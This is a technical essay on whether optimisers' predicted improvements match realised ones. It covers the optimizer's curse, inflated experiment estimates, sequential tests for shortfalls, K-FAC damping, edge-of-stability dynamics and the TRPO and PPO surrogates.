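People who choose the option with the highest estimated value tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, so they should expect to be disappointed on average. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this is true even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average.

Suppose a team has ten candidate updates, none of which would have any effect, and chooses the one with the highest predicted gain. Each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the chosen update's predicted gain averages about 0.015. Since its true gain is zero, the actual gain minus the predicted gain averages −0.015, even though no individual prediction was biased. With 100 candidates, the average would be −0.025.

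The curse is weaker when the candidates' true values differ, since a much better candidate will usually be chosen whatever the errors. In their correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of its simulated figures but confirmed this pattern.

If the team measures the winner on new trials, the lucky error appears only in the prediction, and ρ is too low. If it reuses the trials behind the prediction, the same error appears in both the predicted and the measured effect, and ρ may be close to 1 even though the update achieved nothing. New trials are therefore much better for detecting a bad prediction, but the team has to expect selection alone to lower ρ somewhat.

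An optimiser that follows a gradient is choosing among infinitely many directions, so the curse can be severe. Suppose the estimated gradient has an independent error with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, and the optimiser takes a short step in the direction of steepest descent according to that estimate. When d is large, the ratio measured on new trials averages about

ρ ≈ ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + dσ²)

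where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. The errors make the estimated gradient too long, which inflates the prediction, and they also point the step in a worse direction. If dσ² is as large as ‖g‖², ρ is about ½.

The radius does not appear in this formula, so a shorter step would not help. Doubling the number of trials behind the gradient halves σ² and raises ρ to about ⅔. This suggests a way to diagnose a low ρ, if the measurement of ρ is accurate enough. If shorter steps raise ρ towards 1, the steps were too long. If more trials for the gradient raise it, the local model was noisy. If neither works, the local model probably has a systematic error, such as one caused by data from the wrong conditions.

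### The same curse in product experiments

Technology companies routinely test a change to a product by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. They launch the changes that do well, and often add up the estimated gains to report what a team achieved in a year. Each test's estimate serves as a prediction of the launch's effect.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that launched changes at Meta tend to have inflated estimates. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that this bias would persist even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each one has a limited number of users.

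For example, suppose a company tests 1,000 changes whose true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.1%, and the company launches every change with an estimated gain above 0.2%. It will launch about 79 changes. Their estimated gains will add up to about 21%, but their true gains will add up to only about 10%.

A company can measure the true total effect of many launched changes with a holdout, a single randomised experiment that tests them together. Goetz-Weiss and Cai recommend this in *Two ways to measure the cumulative impact of experiments* and warn that adding up the estimated gains almost always overstates the true total.

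The alternative is to correct the estimates. A standard correction multiplies each one by v/(v + σ²), where σ is its standard error and v is the variance of the true effects. In the example v equals σ², so the correction halves every estimate and makes their total correct. But it would also halve an estimated gain of 1%, which is ten standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be due to noise if large effects sometimes occur. Mudd and colleagues therefore let v grow with the estimate. Their formula reduces an estimated gain of 0.2% to 0.11%, but one of 1% only to 0.96%.

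Someone with a record of past updates could shrink new predictions in the same way before computing ρ. Otherwise, selection will make even an unbiased local model appear to be failing.

### Small gaps that add up

Suppose a team accepts any update with a gap of no more than 0.002 in either direction. It makes 1,000 updates, each with a predicted improvement of 0.005 and a realised improvement of 0.004. Every gap is −0.001, so every update passes, and each has a good ρ of 0.8. But the predicted improvements add up to 5 and the realised improvements to only 4, a shortfall 500 times the tolerance.

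Telling a failing local model from noise takes only one careful comparison of the first and last versions. The realised improvements add up to the last score minus the first, because the intermediate scores cancel, and this total can be checked against the sum of the predictions. The check works like a holdout, but it comes late and does not identify which updates fell short.

A cumulative-sum chart can raise the alarm earlier. After each update, the team adds the shortfall (predicted minus realised improvement) to a running total S and subtracts a small allowance k:

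new S = max(0, old S + shortfall − k)

An investigation begins when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance keeps ordinary noise from building up in S. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long run of good updates from hiding a later failure.

If the errors in the measured gaps are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, a chart with k = 0.005 and h = 0.05 gives a false alarm about once in 930 updates. It detects a lasting shortfall of 0.01 after about 10 updates on average. Checking each gap separately against a fixed limit, set to give the same rate of false alarms, would take about 52 updates to detect that shortfall.

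The team needs a smaller allowance and a higher limit to detect a shortfall as small as 0.001. With k at 0.0005 and h at about 0.19, false alarms are just as rare and detection takes about 230 updates on average. The limit on individual gaps would be almost useless here, because a shortfall this small barely changes how often a gap exceeds it.

### Checking after every update

A cumulative-sum chart will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. When an alarm means halting an expensive training run, a team may prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An ordinary significance test does not provide this limit if the team keeps repeating it as data accumulate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when applied to the accumulating data at 10 evenly spaced points, and 53% at 1,000 points.

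Always-valid tests remain reliable however often people check. One kind keeps a score E that starts at 1. After each update, the team multiplies E by the probability of the observed gap if there were a lasting shortfall, divided by its probability if there were none. For a suspected shortfall of b and normal errors with standard deviation σ, the factor is

exp(b × observed shortfall / σ² − b² / 2σ²)

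If there is no lasting shortfall, this factor averages exactly 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of E ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every update and stop whenever it likes, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole run stays at or below 5%.

The stronger guarantee makes detection slower. If the shortfall is 0.001 and the error is 0.01, the logarithm of E grows by an average of 0.005 per update, so it takes about 600 updates to reach the logarithm of 20, which is about 3. The delay is longer if the local model works well at first and fails later, because E shrinks during the good period and nothing resets it. If the team can tolerate an occasional false alarm, a cumulative-sum chart is better for catching a failure that may begin at any time.

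Dzahini and colleagues need a similar guarantee within a single step. Their algorithm keeps running trials until the standard error is small enough for the current radius, so the results determine when it stops. An ordinary error bound assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance, so they use one that holds for every number of trials at once.

### When harmful updates are rare

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 updates are harmful, and a check flags 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the others. It will flag 8 harmful updates and about 50 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. A team that rolled back every flagged update would discard those harmless updates and still miss two harmful ones.

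If harmful updates fall short of their predictions by 0.02 and the correlation is 0.8, as before, the team needs about 1,550 paired tasks per update to detect 80% of these updates with a 5% false-alarm rate. With about 3,900 tasks per update, the team could still detect 80% and reduce the false alarms from 50 to 1.

Repeating the check on new tasks for only the 58 flagged updates requires less testing. This adds about 6% to the amount of testing and leaves about 6 correct alarms and 2 or 3 false ones, but the two checks together miss 3 or 4 of the 10 harmful updates.

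A second check helps only with false alarms due to chance. If the optimiser's curse makes every prediction too high by 0.015, harmless updates will keep failing the check however many new tasks the team runs. The team should therefore base its threshold on the gaps from past updates it has good reason to think were harmless, instead of assuming such gaps average zero. It can also compare its alarms with rollbacks made at random, a control used in one experiment on language models.

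All these figures also assume that the harm lowers the score that the team measures, since extra trials cannot reveal damage to anything else.

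## How well does the check work when neural networks are trained on a loss?

A few neural network optimisers compute ρ, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement, every step or every few steps. They use it to adjust damping, the extra curvature λ that shortens steps where the local model is unreliable. But most people train networks without this check, and the loss often rises for a step or two even when training is going well. A large gap between predicted and actual improvement may therefore be weaker evidence of a problem here than it is in trust-region theory.

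### Adjusting the damping

Hessian-free optimisation, which James Martens introduced in 2010, uses a second-order local model without storing the table of curvatures. It needs only the product of that table with a chosen vector, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. It then uses conjugate gradients to combine a series of these products into a step that approximately minimises the local model.

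The damping rule uses the classical thresholds. If ρ is above ¾, the optimiser multiplies λ by 2/3, which allows longer steps. If ρ is below ¼, it multiplies λ by 3/2. Otherwise it leaves λ alone.

Martens measured the objective on the full training set and used mini-batches (small samples of the training examples) only for the curvature. Kiros (2013), in *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization*, used mini-batches for everything. Each ρ was then computed from so little data that λ kept swinging up and down, so Kiros moved the multipliers closer to 1, using 99/100 and 100/99. About 40 of these adjustments change λ as much as one of the original adjustments did, so a single noisy ρ has little effect, but λ also responds slowly when the local model really does get worse. Kiros calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" but found that it worked consistently.

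Kiros also describes how ρ can be negative even when a step lowers the loss. To save time, the optimiser starts its search for each step from a shrunken copy of the previous step, and on some tasks it runs only three to five rounds of conjugate gradients. It may therefore stop at a step that the local model still predicts will raise the loss. If the loss falls instead, ρ is negative and the rule increases λ. Kiros made this less likely by shrinking the copied step more in early training.

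K-FAC is a faster relative of Hessian-free optimisation. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, Martens and Grosse (2015) describe the curvature with the Fisher matrix, which records how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its weights. They approximate each layer's part of the matrix by a product of two much smaller matrices, which the optimiser can invert quickly. The optimiser uses this approximation to choose the direction of the step, then uses the exact Fisher matrix to choose its length. When Martens and Grosse skipped the length calculation on one test network, the step did not improve the objective unless the damping was very strong.

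K-FAC applies the ρ rule every five steps, starting from a λ of 150. It multiplies λ by (19/20)⁵, or about 0.77, when ρ is above ¾, and divides λ by it when ρ is below ¼. The rule affects only later steps, so K-FAC keeps a bad step even after measuring a negative ρ.

The two optimisers also define the prediction differently. Kiros leaves damping out of the predicted improvement, while Martens and Grosse use a shortcut that includes it, which makes the predicted improvement smaller. Suppose the objective is exactly quadratic in one parameter and the damping λ equals the true curvature. Then ρ is 1 if the prediction leaves out damping and 1.5 if it includes it. A ρ of 1 from Martens and Grosse's K-FAC could therefore mean that the actual improvement was a third smaller than the undamped prediction.

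### What a same-batch measurement leaves untested

Martens and Grosse write that in K-FAC "all quantities are computed on the current mini-batch". The optimiser predicts the change in loss on one sample of examples, takes the step, and measures the loss again on the same sample. This takes little compute, because the optimiser already has the old loss and needs only one more pass through the network. Using the same sample also avoids the noise from comparing two different samples.

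However, the gradient is exact for the sample that produced it, so a short enough step always gives a ρ close to 1 on that sample. The check can detect a step that was too long or curvature that was wrong, but not an unrepresentative sample.

For example, suppose sampling error contributes three times as much to the squared length of the gradient as the true gradient does. After a short step, the loss on the mini-batch falls by the predicted amount, so ρ is 1. By the formula for the optimiser's curse, the average loss over the full training set falls by only a quarter of that amount. Measuring the loss on a large enough second mini-batch would reveal the shortfall. The original Hessian-free method was less exposed to this problem because it measured both the gradient and the result on the full training set.

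K-FAC computes ρ on a mini-batch, which stands in for the full training set, which in turn stands in for all the data the network might be given. ρ is therefore only indirect evidence of how an update changes the loss on all that data, which is what the engineers want to know.

### What the leading optimisers do

Clarke and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Studying K-FAC Heuristics by Viewing Adam through a Second-Order Lens*, tested whether K-FAC's rule would help Adam, a simpler optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. Their version, AdamQLR, keeps Adam's directions but sets the length of each step with a damped local model, and adjusts the damping with ρ. They conclude that these additions vary in effectiveness when separated from the rest of K-FAC. But AdamQLR with default settings often performed about as well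 as other optimisers with tuned ones, so the check may at least save some tuning.

The leading optimisers of 2025 and 2026 do not include this check. AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls the weights towards zero, is the standard choice for language models, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Its main rival, Muon, which has trained models such as the Kimi K2 line, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few large directions do not dominate it (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). SOAP, another rival, runs AdamW in a rotated set of coordinates (*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). Shampoo and ScheduleFree won the two tracks of the AlgoPerf optimiser competition, according to *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025). None of these update rules predicts how much the loss will change,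 so none can compute ρ.

Engineers instead choose a step size, or a schedule of step sizes, before training starts. They often train with several candidates and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* does this separately for AdamW and Muon, because AdamW's best step size is much too large for Muon. The choice depends on the result of a whole run, regardless of how many individual steps increased the loss.

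### When a rising loss is normal

Plain gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient and η is now the step size (it was the acceptance threshold in the trust-region algorithm). The sharpness S is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Suppose the gradient points along the sharpest direction, so that multiplying it by the Hessian gives Sg. The second-order local model then predicts that the loss will change by

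−η|g|² + ½η²S|g|² = −η|g|²(1 − ηS/2)

The first term is the decrease in loss from moving downhill, and the second is the increase from overshooting. They cancel when S = 2/η, and above that limit the local model predicts that the loss will rise. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100.

| Sharpness S | First-order predicted change, if \|g\| = 1 | Second-order predicted change | Each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by |
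|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.02 | −0.002 | −0.8 |
| 100 | −0.02 | 0 | −1 |
| 110 | −0.02 | +0.002 | −1.2 |

The minus signs in the last column mean that the weights jump across the valley on each step. On a quadratic objective with a sharpness of 110, the jumps would become 38 times as large after 20 steps.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness tended to rise during training until it reached this limit, 2/η, and then hovered at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling in the long run. They call this regime the edge of stability. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training examples, so sampling noise could not explain the results.

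They also tested the second-order local model directly by building it at six points during the training of a small image classifier and running gradient descent on it instead of on the real loss. At the three points before training reached the edge of stability, the loss curve on the local model almost overlapped with the real one. At the three points after, the loss on the local model quickly diverged, while real training continued to make uneven progress.

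Shortening the step after every such failure would make training much slower. For the image network VGG, Cohen and colleagues calculate that keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would require at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a much larger step size took 329. On the small classifier, they tried resetting the step size to 1/S at every step, which makes the loss fall every time. This was slower than keeping the step size fixed at its initial value, even though the fixed step size often made the loss rise. These comparisons are for plain gradient descent, whereas K-FAC already takes shorter steps along sharp directions.

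With mini-batches there is no single limit that the sharpness always reaches, but something similar seems to happen. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in language models by searching along the direction of an actual update for the smallest step size that raises the loss. The search usually takes only five or six passes through the network. Small language models trained with AdamW behaved as if at the edge of stability. In the open OLMo-2 language models, the sharpness kept rising during training at sizes up to 7 billion parameters.

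Kalra and colleagues used the same search to find how large a fine-tuning step could be before the loss on the original training data began to rise. Larger steps than this gave better results on a mathematics test, but steps within the limit gave better results on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so whether the rise was a failure depended on what the model was for.

### Why the oscillation stops growing

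A simple valley shows what the second-order model leaves out. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = ½yx² − y

where x is the distance from the valley floor and y is the position along it. The floor slopes down as y increases, but the curvature across the valley is y, so the walls also get steeper. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studies a slightly richer version of this example. With η = 0.02, each step of gradient descent changes the two parameters as follows:

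new x = (1 − 0.02y)x

new y = y + 0.02 − 0.01x²

Suppose x is 0.1 and y is 101, just past the limit of 100. A second-order model built on the valley floor at y = 101 has a fixed curvature across the valley, so each step multiplies x by −1.02. Under this model, the magnitude of x would be about 2,000 after 500 steps.

In the real valley x also grows at first. But once x² exceeds 2, the second equation makes y fall, which carries the weights back to where the valley is wider. The oscillation in x peaks at about 4, and y drops to about 98. While y is below 100, the oscillation shrinks until y starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats roughly every 300 steps. The local model predicts neither the fall in y nor the cycle because it omits the third-order term ½(y − 101)x².

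Real networks have the same feedback. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain it by averaging the gradient over the two sides of the valley. The steep slopes point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving

∇L + ½x²∇S

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the valley floor and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Gradient descent therefore lowers the sharpness as well as the loss whenever it oscillates. The effect grows with the square of the oscillation, so it is negligible at first and then takes over quickly. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness tends to rise in the first place.

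### Predicting the average path

In the example, the only way to make progress along the valley is to increase the sharpness, so training stalls near y = 100. A network has many other directions in which the loss can fall. The central flow, which Cohen and colleagues derive, is a smooth path that follows these directions. It removes the part of the downhill movement that would push the sharpness past 2/η, and keeps the rest. When the network is oscillating in one direction, the equation is

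dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where w is the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The equation does not need σ² as an input, because only one value will hold the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In the example that value is 2.

The flow also predicts the average loss, which is the loss along the smooth path plus σ²/η. In the example, the loss on the valley floor is −100 and the oscillation adds 100, so the predicted average is zero. The loss along the smooth path never rises, even while the measured loss jumps up and down.

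Cohen and colleagues tested these predictions on several kinds of network, all with full-batch training. The central flow stayed close to the real weights over long stretches of training, and its predicted average loss closely matched the smoothed training curve. The usual smooth approximation, which ignores the oscillation, drifted away from the real weights once the networks reached the edge of stability. The central flow was less accurate with very large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. Its errors also built up more often with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

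*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) extends the idea by replacing the single path with three linked equations for the oscillation's centre, direction and size. The oscillation grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below, so the sharpness settles near this limit without the equations imposing it. In a test with η = 0.02, Edge Flow also reproduced the spikes in the loss that occurred when the sharpness first reached the limit of 100. The central flow averages these spikes away.

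Berthier separates three time scales: the jumps from side to side, the slower cycle in which the oscillation grows and shrinks, and the still slower movement along the valley. He derives the central flow as the limit when the valley is very steep compared with the slope of its floor. He presents this as a well-supported conjecture and notes that the flow's predictions fail in some artificial cases. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows that the central flow averages over both the jumps and the cycle, while another method, rod flow, averages over only the jumps. The paper also extends both methods to Adam and AdamW.

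### Choosing the time scale of the prediction

At the edge of stability, how well a model predicts the loss depends on the time scale. The first-order local model predicts that every step will lower the loss, which is often wrong. The second-order model can be accurate for the next step. In tests on small image classifiers, Kalra and colleagues found that the step size at which the loss began to rise stayed close to the one this model implied. But Cohen and colleagues showed that the model soon fails when used to predict a series of steps. The central flow predicts the average loss over a long stretch of training, but not whether the next step will raise the loss.

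ρ is particularly unhelpful here for single steps. With the first-order model it is negative whenever the loss rises, including on steps that belong to a successful run. With the second-order model the predicted change may be close to zero, so small errors can make ρ enormous.

A team that uses gaps as a warning therefore has to decide how many steps each prediction should cover. In the valley example, averaging the loss over 50 steps would remove the effect of the individual jumps, but the average would still swing widely over each 300-step cycle. Averaging over several cycles would remove most of those swings too, but the team would then notice a real failure hundreds of steps later.

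The team also needs to predict the average loss, and the central flow is not yet a practical way to do this for large language models. Computing it requires repeatedly calculating the sharpest directions, and Cohen and colleagues leave its extension to mini-batch training as an open question. For now, a team would probably have to base the prediction on earlier runs.

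## How do reinforcement-learning methods predict improvement, and do the gains appear?

In reinforcement learning, an update to the policy changes which situations come up, whereas a network that learns from a fixed set of examples sees the same examples after each update. A robot that starts to walk faster may lose its balance in new ways. Nobody knows exactly which situations a new policy will reach until they run it, so reinforcement-learning methods choose each update with a surrogate, a local model of the return computed from the old policy's data.

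Unlike AdamW and Muon, these methods use a surrogate to predict how much an update will raise the return. But the two best known, TRPO and PPO, never compare that prediction with the return the new policy achieves.

### From an exact identity to a surrogate

Let V(s) be the reward that the old policy would collect, on average, from situation s onwards. If an action earns a reward r and leads to situation s′, its advantage is the average of

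r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, so a reward that comes one step later counts γ times as much.

Now run the new policy for an episode and add up the advantages of its actions, discounting the later ones. Each V(s′) cancels with the V(s) of the next step. All that remains is the total reward that the new policy collected, minus V at the starting point, and the average of this is the new return minus the old return. Grouping the steps by situation gives

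J(new) − J(old) = Σₛ d_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

Here J is the return, π_new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation s, and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. The term d_new(s) is the average number of times the new policy visits s in an episode, with later visits discounted. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, credit this identity to Kakade and Langford. The identity is exact for any two policies.

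To use it as a forecast, someone would need to know d_new before running the new policy. The surrogate gets round this with a single substitution, which is to use the old policy's visits instead:

predicted improvement = Σₛ d_old(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

The surrogate matches the true objective's value and slope at the old policy, so if the advantages are exact, ρ tends to 1 as the update shrinks. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also describes the surrogate as more accurate when the old and new policies are closer.

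The identity also shows that the substitution is harmless when the new policy's actions have an average advantage of at least zero in every situation, because the return then cannot fall, however the visits change. The return can therefore fall only if the update makes behaviour worse in some situation. Schulman and colleagues expect this to be hard to avoid, because the advantages are only estimates and the network can only approximate the policy derived from them. A network also uses the same weights in every situation, so a change that improves behaviour in one may worsen it in another.

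### A policy that visits the wrong room more often

Suppose each episode starts in a first room, where the policy either enters a second room or ends the episode with a reward of 0. In the second room, a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad action gives −9, and either one ends the episode. There is no discounting.

The old policy enters the second room 10% of the time and always takes the good action there, so its return is 0.1. After an update, the policy enters 90% of the time but takes the bad action in 20% of its visits. A visit now earns −1 on average, so the return falls by 1.0 to −0.9.

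Under the old policy, the second room is worth 1. Entering it therefore has an advantage of 0.9, and going home has an advantage of −0.1. The new policy's choices in the first room have an average advantage of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8. In the second room, the bad action has an advantage of −10, and the new policy takes it a fifth of the time, so its average advantage there is −2.

| Room | Average advantage per visit | Visits, old policy | Visits, new policy | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution |
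|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | −2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Total | | | | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The surrogate includes the bad action with its correct value. It is wrong only because it uses a rate of one visit to the second room per ten episodes, while the new policy makes nine.

A smaller update would have worked. If the policy moves a fraction t of the way from the old probabilities to the new ones, the predicted improvement is 0.6t and the realised improvement is 0.6t − 1.6t², so

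ρ = 1 − (8/3)t

| Fraction t | Predicted improvement | Realised improvement | ρ | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.87 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.044 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −1.67 | 1.62 |

(The last column averages the divergence over the situations that the old policy visits.)

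The gap is −1.6t² because it is the product of two changes. The policy makes 0.8t more visits to the second room, and does 2t worse on each of them. Halving the update halves both changes, so the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size.

The classical trust-region rule would handle this well. It would reject the full update, cut the step to a quarter of its size, and accept the smaller update, which has a ρ of 0.33 and raises the return by 0.05. A new surrogate built from the new policy's data would then predict that going further in the same direction will lower the return.

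These figures assume that the surrogate has exact advantages. In practice it has to estimate them from the old policy's data, which here contain no examples of the bad action. A surrogate based only on that data would leave out the −0.2 and predict a gain of 0.8. Then ρ would tend to 0.75 rather than 1 as the update shrinks, because the predicted slope is wrong. Real policies usually give every action some probability, but that may not help much. If the old policy took the bad action once in 10,000 visits, a batch of 2,000 visits would probably not include it.

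### TRPO replaces the check with a limit

Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, started from a guarantee. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues prove that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ predicted improvement − C × KL_max, where C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation, and A_max is the size of the largest advantage. Keeping the old policy makes the right-hand side zero, so choosing the policy that maximises that side can never lower the return. With exact advantages, we would know the update was safe without measuring the new return.

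The guarantee is hard to use because C is so large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600. Suppose an update moves 10 percentage points of probability from one action to another, as when the commuter went from cycling 50% of the time to 60%. The KL divergence is about 0.02, so the penalty is about 800. But the discounted visits add up to 100, and the two actions' advantages differ by at most 2, so the predicted improvement is at most 0.1 × 100 × 2 = 20. To guarantee any gain, the update could shift no more than about 0.25 percentage points of probability in the situation where it changes the policy most.

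The constant is so large because the bound has to cover the worst case, which most updates don't produce. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, so two slightly different policies can drift into different situations and then lose reward over many steps as a result.

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty would make the steps very small, so TRPO replaces it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. The limit applies to the average divergence over the situations in the data, since limiting it in every possible situation would be impractical. Current methods for training language models still start from this theory. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) begins with the same surrogate and a version of the same bound, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces the worst-case divergence with a batch average for the same practical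 reason.

Each TRPO update has three stages:

1. Approximate the surrogate by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic, and use conjugate gradients to find the best step within the limit.
2. Compute the real surrogate and the real KL divergence at the proposed policy, using the old data.
3. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence is over the limit, shorten the step and repeat stage 2.

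This backtracking, called a line search, tests only whether the line and the quadratic approximated the surrogate and the KL divergence well. Although it resembles a trust-region check, it does not test whether the surrogate approximated the return well, because that would require data from the new policy. In the two-room example, the surrogate improves at every fraction t, so only the KL limit can stop the update. With a limit of 0.35, TRPO would accept half of the update, and the return would fall by 0.1.

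*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) points out that the best update within the limit can never have a negative predicted gain, so a predicted gain from the surrogate is weak evidence that the update will help.

The version with an average KL limit has a guarantee, but it is very loose. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the return can fall by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the limit. With the same discount factor and largest advantage, and a KL limit of 0.07, that amount is about 3,700. The identity already rules out any loss above 100, so the bound adds nothing at that setting. The better evidence for TRPO comes from experiments, in which Schulman and colleagues found that it tended to improve the return steadily in simulated swimming, hopping and walking and in Atari games, with little tuning.

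### What PPO's clipping limits

TRPO is complicated to run, so Schulman and several colleagues at OpenAI designed a simpler alternative. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, uses ordinary gradient steps and puts the limit inside the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define a probability ratio r for each action in the data, which is the new policy's probability of taking that action divided by the old policy's. PPO then maximises the average of

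min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where A is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. (The width of 0.2 is adjustable.) Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still earns nothing. The same is true of making a bad action more than 20% less likely. But if an update moves an action's probability the wrong way, the objective counts the whole of the damage.

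Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy, but the policy can still move past that limit. In the two-room example, the decisions to enter stop contributing to the gradient once the probability of entering rises from 10% to 12%. The decisions to go home have a negative advantage, and they keep contributing until the probability of going home falls from 90% to 72%. The clipped objective therefore favors raising the probability of entering to 28%, nearly three times its original value. Examples from other situations might change the shared weights in a way that raises it further, and the clipped terms would not reverse this because they are flat beyond 28%.

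*Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes clipping as removing the incentive to move away from the old policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) calls clipping an approximation to a trust region. But *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) says that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, though a separate theory gives it some guarantees of improvement.

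The clipped objective can also overestimate the real return. Schulman and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic estimate because it is never higher than the unclipped surrogate, but that surrogate can itself be far above the real return. For the full two-room update, with data that contain no bad actions, the unclipped surrogate predicts a gain of 0.8 and the clipped one a gain of 0.036, but the return falls by 1.0.

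Even so, PPO needs some limit of this kind. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of it on seven simulated robots, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. It fell to −0.39 with no limit, mainly because one robot ended up much worse than random.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" also tested a penalty on the KL divergence with an adjustable weight. The weight doubles if an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times as far as intended, and halves if it moves the policy less than two-thirds as far. The best version scored 0.74. The rule resembles how a trust-region method adjusts its radius, except that it responds to how far the policy moved, regardless of whether the return rose or fell.

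### Measuring whether the gains appeared

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tested the predictions directly in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018). They trained small networks with TRPO and PPO to control three simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker and a hopper. Each update used data from 2,048 decisions, a typical number at the time. To measure the updates' actual effects, they collected far more data than a normal training run would.

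They first estimated the true gradient from ten million decisions and compared it with gradients estimated from smaller samples, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With about 2,000 decisions the similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative. It was lower on harder tasks and later in training. The steps that the algorithms computed from these gradients had the same problem.

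This alone should make ρ low. The average ρ for a short plain gradient step is roughly the square of the cosine similarity, by the formula for the optimiser's curse. A similarity of 0.3 would give a ρ of about 0.09 on new data, and shortening the step would not raise it.

The value network, a second network that estimates V and is used to estimate the advantages, was another source of error. It fitted its training targets well, but its estimates of the true value were off by about 50% on the walker. It still helped, since policies trained without such a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

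Next, the researchers measured the return along the path of an update. They took the policy before the update, moved it by different amounts in the direction of the step, and estimated the true reward at each point from a million decisions. They plotted this next to the surrogate:

| | Early in training | Later, about 2,000 decisions per update | Later, with far more data per update |
|---|---|---|---|
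| TRPO | Surrogate and reward roughly agree | Often disagree | Agree much more closely |
| PPO | Surrogate and reward roughly agree | Often disagree | Step still leads to lower reward |

In many of the later cases, moving in the direction of the step raised the surrogate but lowered the true reward, so ρ was negative. Neither algorithm had a way to detect this.

More data largely fixed the problem for TRPO, which suggests that noise caused it. More data did not fix it for PPO, which suggests a systematic error, but the experiment does not identify the cause. Besides the difference in objectives, PPO took ten passes over each batch with Adam, and Ilyas and colleagues clipped and normalised rewards for PPO but not for TRPO. Any of these differences could have made the surrogate diverge from the true reward. The evidence also comes from plots of individual training runs, so it is better evidence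 that harmful steps occurred than of how common they were.

The policies kept improving anyway. Many steps with a small average benefit can add up to a large gain even if a good number of them do harm, just as training loss can fall over a long run while rising on many individual steps. Later theory supports this. In *Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2020) prove that a version of TRPO approaches the best possible policy in problems small enough to list every situation. Their proof for the sample-based version does not require each update to improve the policy, which lets the method take larger steps than earlier theory allowed.

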